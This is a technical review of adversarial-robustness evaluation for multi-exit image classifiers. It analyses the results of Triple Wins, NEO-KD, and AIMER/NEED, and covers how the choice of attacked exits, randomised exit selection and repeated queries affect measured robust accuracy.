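Hu and colleagues added early exits to three standard networks, trained them adversarially, and scored the deployed models with their entropy thresholds in force. The network with the most exits was a ResNet-38 for CIFAR-10, which had seven. They trained one version normally, and others against single attacks on the last exit, average attacks or max-average attacks. These are some of the robust accuracies, in percent, under PGD-20 with a limit of 8/255:

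| Attack in the test | Normal training | Trained against last-exit attacks | Trained against max-average attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 0.12 | 12.02 | 69.71 |
| Exit 2 | 0.01 | 5.58 | 63.11 |
| Last exit | 0.13 | 42.74 | 49.82 |
| Average | 0.01 | 9.14 | 43.32 |
| Max-average | 0.01 | 7.15 | 43.43 |

The middle column is the most useful for a tester. A developer who trained and tested against attacks on the last exit would report 42.74 percent accuracy, but an attack on exit 2 reduces it to 5.58 percent. This is probably because training included no attacks aimed at exit 2, so PGD can make its answer wrong but confident enough to stop the computation there. Single-step FGSM aimed at exit 2 left accuracy at 53.87 percent, so a test using only that weaker attack would have missed the problem.

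The "triple wins" of the title are accuracy, robustness and efficiency. An ordinary ResNet-38 with adversarial training had 83.62 percent clean accuracy and 42.29 percent robust accuracy. The seven-exit version, trained against max-average attacks, had 83.79 and 43.32 percent and used 27 percent less computation. The abstract gives the savings as over 30 percent, but only one of the three models trained this way saved that much. It was the model for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and it saved 34 percent. MobileNetV2 gained 0.07 points in robust accuracy.

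Hu and colleagues report the lowest score from nine attacks on the seven-exit ResNet: seven single attacks, the average and the max-average. Their "worst case" is therefore the lowest of nine separate averages over the test set. Different attacks can break different images, so counting an image as broken if any of the nine attacks succeeds would give the same score or a lower one. The multi-exit network's gain of about one point might disappear under that count. Under FGSM there was already no gain, as the multi-exit network scored 51.05 percent and the ordinary one 51.11 percent.

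### A network that always answers from exit 3

In a threshold model, it is hard to tell how much of an attack's failure comes from aiming at the wrong exit, because the perturbation also affects which exit answers. *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game* has a cleaner experiment. Xu and colleagues took an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with four exits, made it answer every CIFAR-10 image from exit 3, and varied only the exits under attack. The figures are robust accuracies in percent at 8/255, each the mean of five runs:

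| Attacked exits | FGSM | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.04 | 75.43 | 75.44 | 80.15 |
| 2 | 66.96 | 65.76 | 65.41 | 74.28 |
| 3 | 52.83 | 45.86 | 43.24 | 42.41 |
| 4 | 60.29 | 56.54 | 54.12 | 59.34 |
| All four (average) | 56.54 | 52.09 | 50.51 | 56.49 |
| Max-average | 54.32 | 50.26 | 49.72 | 55.92 |

(For PGD-20 on exit 4, the main paper prints 56.04 where its supplement has 56.54.)

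A tester who attacked the last exit would overstate this model's robustness by about 11 points with PGD-20 and by 17 points with AutoAttack. Xu and colleagues call the cause attack-defence mismatch, meaning that the attacker targets different exits from the ones that give the answer.

A stronger attack does little to make up for a badly chosen target. Going from one step of FGSM to 100 steps of PGD lowers accuracy by almost 10 points when the target is exit 3, but not at all when it is exit 1. With exit 1 as the target, the extra steps raise a loss that doesn't directly affect the model's answer. AutoAttack is the strongest attack in the table when it targets exit 3, but weaker than PGD-20 in every other row. Xu and colleagues suspect that its gradient-free part generalises poorly to exits it did not attack. AutoAttack's stopping rule may also contribute, since it moves on from an image once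 the attacked classifier is wrong, even if the other exits are barely affected.

Exit 4 is a better substitute target than exit 1, probably because of the network's structure. Exit 3 uses the output of the first three blocks, and exit 4 also depends on that output. Exit 1 depends only on the first block, so an attack on it can leave the later features that exit 3 uses largely intact.

The max-average row shows that the weakness from the toy example also occurs in a real network. The attack's candidates included the exit-3 images, which alone would have reduced accuracy to 45.86 percent. The attack instead left accuracy at 50.26 percent because it often selected an image made for another exit.

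### Too few exits, too many, or the wrong ones

Xu and colleagues extended the comparison to networks whose output is the average of several exits, and described how each kind of mismatch weakens an attack.

If the attacker targets only some of the exits in the average, the others can still give the right answer and pull the average towards it. If the attacker targets more exits than the model uses, part of the effort is wasted. PGD follows the sign of the combined gradient, so the extra exits can even push a pixel the wrong way. Suppose the model answers from exit 3, where the loss has a gradient of +0.2 with respect to a pixel, but the gradients at the other three exits are −0.1 each. The sum is −0.1, so an average attack lowers the pixel, which reduces the loss at exit 3. If the model uses none of the attacked exits, the attack works only as far as it carries over through shared layers.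 If the attacked exits and the answering exits overlap only partly, the first two problems both occur.

From these observations they adopt a general rule. With Acc(A, D) for the robust accuracy when the attacker targets the set of exits A and the model answers from the set D, they assume that

$$\text{Acc}(A,D)\ \ge\ \text{Acc}(D,D)\quad\text{whenever } A\neq D.$$

This assumption is unproven. Xu and colleagues report rare exceptions in their measurements and attribute them to imprecise estimates. That is plausible, because each estimate came from 640 images (five batches of 128), which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points when accuracy is near 50 percent.

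Some exceptions could still be real. PGD can get stuck when maximizing one exit's loss and do better by following another's. Also, when a model averages the raw scores of several exits, the matched attack raises the mean of the exits' separate losses, not the loss of the averaged scores. Cross-entropy is convex in the scores, so the loss of the averaged scores can never exceed the mean of the separate losses, and it can stay low while the attack raises that mean.

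For models that use exit thresholds, no single one of the three recipes is reliably the strongest. These are PGD-20 results from Xu and colleagues, again in percent:

| Model and dataset | Last exit | Average | Max-average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-10 | 42.31 | 43.65 | 48.96 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 56.71 | 52.09 | 50.57 |
| MSDNet, Tiny ImageNet | 19.67 | 10.63 | 18.31 |

The strongest recipe differs from row to row. On Tiny ImageNet, a tester who attacked only the last exit would report almost twice the accuracy that the average attack leaves. Running all three recipes and keeping the lowest result is better than choosing one in advance, but this still leaves out attacks on combinations such as exits 2 and 3. To search over such combinations, Xu and colleagues propose a game-theoretic method.

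### How far attacks carry over

A mismatch between the attacked exit and the one that answers would matter little if every attack on one exit also fooled the rest. Hu and colleagues hold that attacks transfer poorly between exits, so a model can escape a single attack by answering from another exit. *NEO-KD* (Ham, Park and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, starts from the concern that exits share so many parameters that an attack on one damages all the others.

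The strong carry-over that Haque and Yang found from the last exit to the first supports the second view.

They also tested transfer between whole networks, for an attacker who can't see inside the target and doesn't know whether it has early exits. They trained substitute models on the target's answers to held-out images and to noisy or brightened copies, then attacked the substitutes with FGSM and PGD. On average, the resulting images fooled the target more often when the substitute had early exits and the target was an ordinary network than when the roles were reversed. A momentum-based attack and a test on Tiny ImageNet gave the same ordering. For PGD, more than 70 percent of the images made on early-exit substitutes came from the first three exits, so perturbations aimed at a shallow exit can fool the final output of a different network.

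Haque and Yang take the difference as evidence that early exits make networks more robust to transferred attacks, but their comparison doesn't establish this because they also swapped the architectures when they reversed the direction. For example, they compared attacks from an ordinary ResNet-56 on an early-exit VGG with attacks from an early-exit VGG on an ordinary ResNet-56. Some of the difference may come from VGG being a better substitute than ResNet-56. Only the pair that used MobileNet on both sides avoids this problem.

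*NEO-KD* reports a more detailed measurement on an MSDNet with seven exits, adversarially trained on CIFAR-100. Ham and colleagues selected the test images that every exit classified correctly, attacked each exit in turn with PGD-50, and recorded how often each of the seven exits was then wrong. On average, the attacks succeeded on 77 percent of images at the attacked exit and 24 percent at the others. An attack on exit 6 succeeded at exit 7 on 42 percent of images, while an attack on exit 7 succeeded at exit 1 on 16 percent. By these figures, the dependence between exits that motivated *NEO-KD* is strong for some neighbours and weak for distant exits.

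### The two losses in *NEO-KD*

*NEO-KD* is a training method that aims to make each exit more robust and to reduce the transfer of attacks between exits. It uses distillation, which trains a network to reproduce another prediction (the teacher) rather than only the correct label. Here the teachers are the network's own predictions on the unaltered image.

The first loss, neighbour distillation, trains exit i on the altered image x′ to match the average clean prediction of exits i − 1, i and i + 1:

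$$N_i=\ell\Big(f_i(x'),\ \tfrac{1}{3}\big[f_{i-1}(x)+f_i(x)+f_{i+1}(x)\big]\Big).$$

The first and last exits have only one neighbour, so their averages cover two exits. Each exit gets a slightly different teacher, whereas the usual form of self-distillation trains every exit to match the last one.

The second loss, orthogonal distillation, is meant to make the exits disagree about the wrong classes:

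$$O_i=\ell\big(f_i(x'),\ T_i(f_i(x))\big).$$

The operation T_i keeps the probabilities of the correct class and a few randomly chosen wrong classes, sets the others to zero, and rescales those it kept to sum to one. Each wrong class goes to at most one exit, and the allocation changes every epoch (one pass through the training data). With three exits and ten classes, each exit keeps three of the nine wrong classes. For a smaller example, suppose there are four classes and an exit gives a picture of a cat the probabilities cat 0.6, dog 0.2, fox 0.1 and wolf 0.1. If dog is the only wrong class kept for that exit, its target is cat 0.75 and dog 0.25. Another exit's target might include only cat and fox.

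The full objective adds these terms to ordinary adversarial training:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big[\ell(f_i(x),y)+\ell(f_i(x'),y)+\gamma_i\,(3N_i+O_i)\Big],$$

where γ_i is 1, or 1.5 for the later exits of the deeper networks. Ham and colleagues generated the training attacks with seven steps of PGD and the max-average recipe. They tested with 50 steps, using average and max-average attacks, and scored every exit separately on the whole test set. The table gives the mean robust accuracy over the exits, in percent, with a limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for the other two datasets:

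| Dataset | Average attack: adversarial training only | Average attack: *NEO-KD* | Max-average attack: adversarial training only | Max-average attack: *NEO-KD* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.04 | 44.20 | 45.91 | 48.30 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.61 | 30.56 | 31.84 | 33.30 |
| ImageNet | 25.58 | 29.98 | 30.45 | 32.37 |

*NEO-KD* also tests models that stop once their confidence passes a threshold and answer with the average of all the exits run so far. Under the average attack, the *NEO-KD* model needed 10.59 million operations per image to reach 41.21 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a model trained with adversarial training alone needed 20.46 million.

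### Is lower transfer the same as robustness?

Ham and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to lower transfer between exits. Their own measurements give only partial support. The next table averages their CIFAR-100 transfer results and adds the ratio of the two success rates:

| Training | Attack success at the attacked exit | Attack success at the other exits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 77.2% | 23.7% | 0.31 |
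| With the last exit as teacher | 74.6% | 33.4% | 0.45 |
| With neighbour distillation | 65.1% | 22.8% | 0.35 |
| *NEO-KD* (both losses) | 60.8% | 20.1% | 0.33 |

*NEO-KD* reduces attack transfer to other exits by 3.6 points, but it reduces success at the attacked exit by 16. The ratio of transfer to success at the attacked exit is therefore slightly higher than with adversarial training alone. Adding orthogonal distillation to neighbour distillation lowers this ratio a little. Used alone on CIFAR-10, however, orthogonal distillation gave 39.01 percent robust accuracy under the average attack, a point lower than adversarial training alone. Neighbour distillation alone gave 40.97 percent, and the two together gave 44.20. The two losses evidently work better together, but the results don't show that lower transfer is the reason.

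The drop from 77 to 61 percent is better evidence of real robustness than the drop in transfer, because it comes from attacking the same exit whose answer is scored. However, each network was tested on the images that all its own exits classified correctly, so the sets of images may differ. Distillation might also make PGD's gradients less useful without making the network more robust, and testing with a varied set of attacks would help rule that out.

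The AutoAttack test in *NEO-KD* can't be used for this. It counts an attack as successful only when all seven exits misclassify the image, so a perturbation that causes errors at six exits counts as a failed attack. For the network without distillation, mean accuracy was 37.98 percent under this version of AutoAttack and 18.05 percent under PGD-100. *NEO-KD* acknowledges that its adapted attacks are relatively weak. Its results for AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack are also identical to the second decimal at every exit, which looks like a copying error.

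Another problem is that the main accuracy figures come from attacks on all the exits but measure one exit at a time. For the first exit of the CIFAR-100 network without distillation, accuracy under the max-average attack was 28.04 percent. Direct attacks on that exit succeeded on 81.55 percent of the images that every exit had classified correctly, leaving only 18.45 percent correct. The remaining test images, which at least one exit already gets wrong, are unlikely to be harder to attack, so the first exit's true robust accuracy is probably lower than the reported figure by about 10 points or more. Ham and colleagues note that attacks on later exits tend to produce the highest total loss, so both recipes tend to favor later exits over early ones.

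Xu and colleagues call it an open question whether mismatch is good or bad, since a defender can exploit it deliberately. The answer depends largely on what the attacker can know. If a model picks its exit at random for each query, some mismatch is unavoidable and gives real protection. If it always answers from exit 3, mismatch gives no protection, and the 11-point difference in the ResNet-18 experiment is purely a measurement error. A threshold model is closer to the second case for an attacker with full access, who can check which exit will answer for any given image. Making attacks carry over less between exits does not stop that attacker from aiming at the right exit, but it does make a test aimed at the wrong exit more misleading.

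### A hypothesis about adversarial training

Differences in training might explain the conflicting results on transfer. Attacks may transfer widely between the exits of normally trained networks, but much less between those of adversarially trained ones. No experiment described here tests this hypothesis directly.

Two of the results can be roughly compared. Haque and Yang, who mention no adversarial training, found that more than 77 percent of the images that fooled the last exit also changed the first exit's label. In the adversarially trained MSDNet of Ham and colleagues, attacks on the last exit fooled it on 80.03 percent of images and fooled the first exit on 16.38 percent. Even if every image that fooled the first exit also fooled the last, these would be only about 20 percent of the images that fooled the last exit.

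The results of Hu and colleagues fit the same pattern. Their normally trained ResNet-38 had almost no robust accuracy whichever exit they attacked, while the version trained against max-average attacks had between 44 and 70 percent, depending on the exit attacked. This evidence is less direct because they scored the deployed model, where the attacks could also change which exit answered.

With the same architecture and data, using the last exit as a teacher during training raised the success rate of attacks at other exits from 24 to 33 percent (the last-exit-as-teacher row in the transfer table). This makes it more plausible that training matters.

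There are other explanations. The studies use different networks, datasets and exit positions, and Haque and Yang do not say that they counted only images the first exit had originally classified correctly. The perturbation limit could also produce the pattern, even if the exits depend on each other in the same way throughout. A change of 8/255 is far more than PGD needs to fool a normally trained network, so it may fool every exit just because it is so large, whereas it is barely enough to fool an adversarially trained one.

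If the hypothesis holds, attacking only the last exit is least justified for adversarially trained networks, where robust accuracy is most worth reporting. A direct test would train one multi-exit architecture both normally and adversarially, then measure how well attacks transfer between every pair of exits. The normally trained version would need a smaller perturbation limit, chosen so that attacks on both versions succeed equally often at the exit they target.

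## Choosing which exits to attack as a two-player game

Xu and colleagues treat the choice of exits as a game. The attacker picks any set of exits to attack, the defender picks any set to answer from, and the score is the resulting robust accuracy. AIMER (adaptive evaluation of multi-exit robustness) is a test that searches for the attacker's best choice. NEED (Nash equilibrium enhanced defense) searches for the defender's best choice, which usually involves choosing exits at random.

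### How AIMER chooses its target

With B(x) for the permitted images and ℓ_i for the loss at exit i, as before, an attack on a set of exits A is

$$x_A=\arg\max_{x'\in B(x)}\ \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i\in A}\ell_i(x').$$

A single attack has one exit in A, and an average attack has all of them. A defender who answers from a set D averages the raw scores of the exits in D. AIMER then works as follows:

1. List every non-empty set of exits. A network with L exits has 2^L − 1 of them, so four exits give 15 sets.
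2. Estimate a payoff matrix M on five batches of 128 images. The entry M(A, D) is the robust accuracy when the attacker targets A and the model answers from D.
3. Estimate s(D), the share of answers that come from each set D. For a model with a fixed exit, that exit gets a share of 1. For a random model, the attacker knows the probabilities. For a threshold model, run an average attack on a small sample and count how often each exit answers.
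4. For every A, compute the expected accuracy, Σ_D M(A, D) s(D), and attack the set that makes it lowest. If several sets tie, choose among them at random.

The chosen set is called the best response to s. AIMER doesn't change the search method, so a tester can use it with PGD, AutoAttack or any other attack that needs a target.

Xu and colleagues chose five batches by comparing their estimates with a more accurate matrix. The mean squared error was below 0.0001, or a typical error of about one percentage point. Using more than two batches barely changed the final accuracies.

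### A two-exit game worked by hand

A network with two exits has three sets: exit 1, exit 2, and both. Suppose its payoff matrix, in percent, is as follows (the numbers are made up):

| Attacked exits | Answer from exit 1 | Answer from exit 2 | Answer from the average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 40 | 60 | 55 |
| Exit 2 | 70 | 50 | 57 |
| Both | 43 | 53 | 47 |

In each column, the attack does most damage when it targets exactly the exits that answer.

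Now suppose a threshold model answers from exit 1 for 40 percent of attacked images and from exit 2 for the other 60 percent. The model's expected accuracy under an attack on exit 1 is 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 52 percent. It is 58 percent under an attack on exit 2 and 49 percent under an attack on both, so AIMER attacks both. A tester who always attacked the last exit would expect an accuracy 9 points higher.

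The defender can use the same matrix. Against an attacker who knows the choice, always answering from exit 1 gives 40 percent, exit 2 gives 50, and the average gives 47, so exit 2 is the best fixed choice. But the defender can also answer from exit 1 with probability p and from exit 2 otherwise. The expected accuracies are then

- 60 − 20p if the attacker targets exit 1,
- 50 + 20p if the attacker targets exit 2,
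- 53 − 10p if the attacker targets both.

The attacker will pick the lowest of the three. The defender does best where 50 + 20p = 53 − 10p, which gives p = 0.1 and an accuracy of 52 percent. Using the weaker exit one time in ten raises accuracy by two percentage points.

No other mixture does better, even one that includes the average. If the attacker targets exit 2 a third of the time and both exits the rest of the time, the expected accuracy is 52 percent from exit 1, 52 percent from exit 2 and 50.3 percent from the average. The two players' mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

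A random defence can look much better than it is if the tester leaves an attack out of the matrix. If the attacker could target only one exit at a time, the defender would choose p = 0.25 and expect 55 percent accuracy. An attack on both exits reduces the accuracy of that mixture to 50.5 percent.

For larger networks, the defender solves a linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem:

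$$\max_{s,\,v}\ v\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_D M(A,D)\,s(D)\ge v\ \text{ for every } A,\qquad \sum_D s(D)=1,\quad s(D)\ge 0.$$

Here v is the defender's expected accuracy against the best attack in the matrix. NEED solves this problem with the estimated matrix, then draws a set of exits from s each time the model makes a prediction.

### How much lower AIMER's scores are

Xu and colleagues report in their abstract that robustness figures under AutoAttack are 13.52 points lower with AIMER than with previous methods. This result comes from a ResNet-18 that always answers from exit 3, which they built to demonstrate the mismatch. Its robustness is 55.92 percent with a max-average attack and 42.40 percent with AIMER. AIMER's best response on this model is to attack exit 3, as anyone who knew how the model worked would do.

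Threshold models are a better guide to the usual benefit. The table below covers seven of them. The VGG-16 uses the defence from *Triple Wins*, and the others use a faster form of adversarial training for multi-exit networks. In each cell, the first number is the lowest robust accuracy from three older recipes (last exit, average and max-average), and the second is the accuracy with AIMER, both in percent:

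| Network and dataset | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, SVHN | 43.53 / 42.30 | 35.98 / 35.69 | 39.50 / 38.56 |
| MSDNet, CIFAR-10 | 42.31 / 40.47 | 38.40 / 33.73 | 34.22 / 33.64 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 50.57 / 50.47 | 49.53 / 49.10 | 55.29 / 54.98 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 49.64 / 49.23 | 47.90 / 46.68 | 47.32 / 47.02 |
| L2W-DEN, CIFAR-10 | 46.65 / 44.07 | 44.67 / 41.86 | 63.12 / 62.15 |
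| RANet, CIFAR-10 | 45.35 / 44.20 | 43.50 / 42.38 | 43.75 / 43.39 |
| MSDNet, Tiny ImageNet | 10.63 / 10.27 | 10.36 / 10.10 | not reported |

AIMER gives the lower figure in all 20 comparisons, but the gap is less than one point in 12 of them. The largest gap is 4.67 points, for MSDNet on CIFAR-10 under PGD-100.

This comparison favors the older recipes because it uses only the best of the three, chosen after the fact. On that MSDNet under PGD-20, the max-average attack alone left accuracy 8.5 points higher than AIMER did. On these models, AIMER mainly helps by avoiding a bad choice of recipe, and it rarely finds an attack much stronger than the best older one.

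The baselines may also contain a small error. For VGG-16, the last-exit and average attacks have identical scores and standard deviations under three search methods, including PGD-20. This looks like a copying mistake, and it could affect the size of the gap in that row.

Xu and colleagues also generated 200 random defender strategies and compared AIMER with a random attack, a last-exit attack and an average attack. AIMER gave much lower expected accuracies, but the researchers calculated these from the same payoff matrix that AIMER uses to choose its attack. AIMER was therefore guaranteed to do at least as well as the other attacks, so the comparison is weak evidence about real networks.

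### When AutoAttack is weaker than PGD

With AIMER choosing the target, AutoAttack left higher accuracy than PGD-100 on five of the six threshold models that Xu and colleagues tested with both. The gap was very large on L2W-DEN, a multi-exit network based on MSDNet, where accuracy was 62.15 percent under AutoAttack, 41.86 percent under PGD-100, and 51.48 percent under single-step FGSM. AutoAttack includes an improved version of PGD, so it should not do worse than a single gradient step. Its high figure is a sign that it failed, and a tester who reported only AutoAttack would overstate this network's robustness by at least 20 points.

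Xu and colleagues conjecture that AutoAttack's gradient-free part transfers poorly to other exits. This is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap by itself, because that part runs last and so should produce only a minority of the final images.

The more likely cause seems to be that AutoAttack stops once the targeted exits are wrong. PGD uses all its steps to raise the loss further, which makes the image more likely to fool the other exits. This is also a conjecture, because no experiment separates the two explanations.

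*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises testers of random defences to fix the random choice, confirm that the attack works, and then bring the randomness back gradually. A tester could adapt this check to L2W-DEN by making the network answer from one exit and aiming both attacks at that exit. If AutoAttack then did better than PGD-100, the mismatch would be the likely cause of the anomaly. If it still did worse, the AutoAttack implementation would be the first thing to inspect.

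### What NEED gains

Xu and colleagues tested NEED with AIMER as the attacker. The table shows robust accuracy (%) for ordinary single-exit networks and for three ways of getting an answer from a multi-exit network. "Fixed exit" means the main exit.

| Network and dataset | Single-exit network | Fixed exit | Threshold rule | NEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 49.82 | 50.65 | 51.30 | 52.77 |
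| VGG-16, SVHN | 43.35 | 42.33 | 42.33 | 45.32 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 43.78 | 49.37 | 49.23 | 50.78 |
| L2W-DEN, CIFAR-10 | none | 32.84 | 44.12 | 48.03 |
| RANet, CIFAR-10 | none | 38.03 | 44.20 | 45.92 |

On ResNet-18, NEED improves on the single-exit network by 2.95 points, while clean accuracy falls from 84.37 to 83.60 percent. About 0.8 points of the gain come from the multi-exit network, before any random choice. On WideResNet, the multi-exit network accounts for 5.6 points of the 7-point gain.

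A stricter baseline in this game is the best fixed set of exits, which a defender who has the payoff matrix can find without using any randomness. L2W-DEN has only 32.84 percent robust accuracy at its main exit, so another exit or an average may be a much better fixed choice. Xu and colleagues do not compare NEED with the best fixed set, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from randomness.

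The size of the gain also depends heavily on the attack. Xu and colleagues combined NEED with four types of adversarial training on VGG-16 for CIFAR-10. These are the robust accuracies without and with NEED:

| Training method | EoT-PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-based adversarial training | 46.43 / 46.63 | 43.09 / 46.07 |
| TRADES | 45.83 / 45.92 | 42.06 / 47.77 |
| MART | 42.86 / 44.07 | 38.58 / 43.58 |
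| FAT | 42.84 / 45.62 | 38.03 / 43.61 |

EoT-PGD is a version of PGD for models that behave randomly. NEED adds between 0.1 and 2.8 points under it, but between 3.0 and 5.7 under AutoAttack. (The abstract gives 5.58 points as the largest improvement over single-exit networks, although the TRADES row has a gain of 5.71.)

AutoAttack probably exaggerates the benefit of NEED. On the four networks without NEED, it left accuracy 3.0 to 4.7 points lower than PGD-100 did. With NEED, it left accuracy at most about 1 point lower, and for TRADES it left accuracy 1.9 points higher. Xu and colleagues suggest, for similar results on SVHN, that the mismatch disrupts AutoAttack. The EoT-PGD figures are therefore the more cautious estimate, and two of those gains are close to zero.

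NEED may also save less computation than early exits are meant to. It draws the exits without regard to the image, so an easy image can go all the way to the last exit. When it draws several exits, the network has to run to the deepest one. Xu and colleagues do not report how much computation NEED uses per image.

### Averaging over random exits

Expectation over transformation (EoT) is an older way to attack a model that makes random choices. At each step, the attacker samples those choices several times and averages the gradients. EoT needs no payoff matrix, so it is a natural alternative to AIMER.

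Xu and colleagues compared the two on a four-exit ResNet-18 with a threshold rule, using PGD-20:

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| AIMER | 45.22% | 3.9 ms |
| EoT, 1 sample per step | 50.93% | 3.9 ms |
| EoT, 5 samples | 47.37% | 19.3 ms |
| EoT, 10 samples | 45.79% | 38.7 ms |
| EoT, 20 samples | 45.12% | 77.8 ms |

With 20 samples, EoT is as strong as AIMER but takes 20 times as long per image. This comparison excludes the time to compute AIMER's payoff matrix, which was 102 seconds on the same hardware. For a single PGD-20 test on fewer than about 1,400 images, EoT would therefore be faster overall. For 10,000 images, AIMER would take about 2 minutes 20 seconds, including the matrix, and EoT almost 13 minutes.

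The accuracies are harder to interpret because AIMER's is 45.22 percent here but 51.30 percent in the comparison with NEED, apparently for the same type of network, dataset, exit rule and attack. The thresholds or trained weights may differ, but Xu and colleagues do not explain the gap, which is twice as large as NEED's improvement over the single-exit ResNet-18.

### The cost of listing every set

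For a network with four exits, AIMER is faster than the max-average attack because it runs one attack per image instead of four. A full evaluation with six search methods and five repetitions took about 8.3 hours with AIMER and 30.4 hours with max-average. Computing the payoff matrix added very little time.

The number of sets roughly doubles with every additional exit, though. Xu and colleagues list this growth among the method's limitations. If the time per attacked set stayed the same as in their four-exit network, the matrix would take this long:

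| Exits | Sets to attack | Time for the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 102 seconds |
| 7 | 127 | 14 minutes |
| 14 | 16,383 | 31 hours |
| 27 | 134,217,727 | 29 years |

A ResNet-56 with an exit after every residual block would have 27 exits. These estimates assume that the tester attacks each set once and reuses the altered images for every column of the matrix. The tester can reuse them because they do not depend on which exits answer. The pseudocode in the supplement places the attack inside the loop over answering sets, so a tester who followed it literally would run each attack 15 times in a four-exit network.

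A tester can shorten the list by considering only runs of neighbouring exits, such as 2 to 4. This leaves L(L + 1)/2 sets, or 378 for 27 exits, and at the same speed the matrix would take about 43 minutes to compute. But the shorter list may omit the best attack. EoT doesn't need a list, which makes it more attractive for networks with many exits.

### Treating a threshold rule as a lottery

In the game, the defender draws a set of exits at random without looking at the image, whereas in a threshold model the image determines the exit. AIMER replaces the threshold rule with a random draw that has the same average exit frequencies, and this approximation can be seriously wrong.

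For example, suppose that after some attack, exit 1 would be right on 50 of 100 images and exit 2 on the other 50. If each exit answers half of the images, the predicted accuracy under the lottery is 50 percent. But with the same payoff matrix and frequencies, the deployed model could be right on all 100 images or on none. It is right on all of them if exit 1 answers exactly the images it gets right, and wrong on all of them if exit 1 answers exactly the images it gets wrong.

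How often images stop at each exit can also change with the attack. AIMER measures these frequencies under an average attack but may then attack exit 1 alone, which could make many more or many fewer images stop there. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the lottery is a stand-in and leave a more rigorous treatment to future work.

The approximation affects only the choice of exits to attack. The final score still comes from the threshold model's predictions on altered images, so it remains a valid upper bound on robust accuracy. But the bound may be loose, since AIMER may have picked the wrong set of exits.

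A simple method avoids the lottery for threshold models. The tester has to attack every set on the 640 sample images anyway, and can then run the deployed model on the attacked images to see which target leaves the lowest accuracy. This doesn't require the matrix, the frequencies or any further attacks. The method still chooses one target for the whole test set, even though the best target may differ from image to image.

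### What the attacker sees, and how often they can try

NEED's advantage depends on the attacker not knowing which exits the model will draw. In the two-exit example, the equilibrium mixture gives 52 percent accuracy if the draw is secret. An attacker who could see the draw in advance would target whichever exit was drawn, reducing expected accuracy to 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 50 = 49 percent. The defender would then do better by always using exit 2.

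Hiding the exit may be difficult, since a model that stops early usually answers sooner. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) is about attackers who manipulate exit routing to obtain private information about inputs, and it cites a 2024 study of timing channels in adaptive networks. For NEED, learning which exit answered the last query does not reveal the next one if the system makes a fresh draw for each query. The leak matters more if the system reuses a draw, such as for a whole session.

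Fresh draws create a different problem, because the attacker can resubmit the same image until the model gets it wrong. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the Nag Factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). If a random model classifies an image correctly with probability p, it is right N times in a row with probability p^N. For an image that exit 2 gets right and exit 1 gets wrong, the equilibrium mixture has a 90 percent chance of being right on one try, but only a 35 percent chance of being right on all ten of ten tries.

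An attacker with enough tries fails on an image only if every exit in the mixture gets it right. In the example, an attack on both exits leaves exit 1 right on 43 percent of images, so accuracy eventually falls to 43 percent or less. A model that always answers from exit 2 would still be right on 50 percent of images after any number of attempts.

Lucas and colleagues measured this effect with randomised smoothing, a defence that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image. They compared the usual version with one that uses the same noise every time. As the attacker resubmitted CIFAR-10 images, the usual version became less robust than the fixed-noise one, even with 100 copies per vote.

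In their results, randomness helped DiffPure against an attacker with one try. DiffPure adds noise to an image and removes it with a generative model. Its robust accuracy was 88 percent with random noise and 67 percent with one fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns gave 83 percent, and three patterns matched the random version. Neither defence chooses among exits, but the repeated-attempts argument applies to any random choice. NEED's published scores cover only an attacker who gets a single try.

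### Only equal weights

AIMER can attack any set of exits, but it always gives the exits in that set equal weight. Against a defender who uses exit 2 nine times out of ten, an attacker might prefer to weight the loss at exit 2 by 0.9 and the loss at the other exit by 0.1. The payoff matrix doesn't include that attack, and its closest options are attacking exit 2 alone and attacking both exits with equal weight.

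Even if any set of weights were allowed, the loss itself would still have a weakness. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) studies systems that pick one of several separately trained networks at random. Testers had usually attacked these systems by running PGD on the expected loss, which weights each network's loss by the probability of picking it. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for linear classifiers, this attack can miss a successful perturbation.

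A two-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the attacker can move a point by up to 1. Classifier 1 fails if the point moves right by 0.9, and classifier 2 fails if it moves up by 0.9. The system picks between them with equal probability. An attack on the expected loss moves the point diagonally, to about 0.71 right and 0.71 up, where neither classifier fails. Moving the point straight right would have made classifier 1 fail and halved the system's expected accuracy.

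The alternative attack, ARC, targets the networks one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be used. It estimates the direction of that network's nearest decision boundary, moves the image that way, and keeps the change unless the expected accuracy of the whole system rises. For a pair of ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, robust accuracy was 61.10 percent under PGD on the expected loss and 40.71 percent under ARC. A single adversarially trained ResNet-20 had 45.66 percent, so the randomized pair appeared about 15 points more robust when tested with PGD but was about 5 points less robust under ARC.

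Running PGD on the same loss with ten random restarts did not fix the problem. It left accuracy at 62.95 percent, slightly higher than before, because a higher expected loss does not necessarily mean more wrong answers. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probabilities and tested with ARC, the best mixture always used only the first network. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes a stronger version of ARC that visits the networks in random order.

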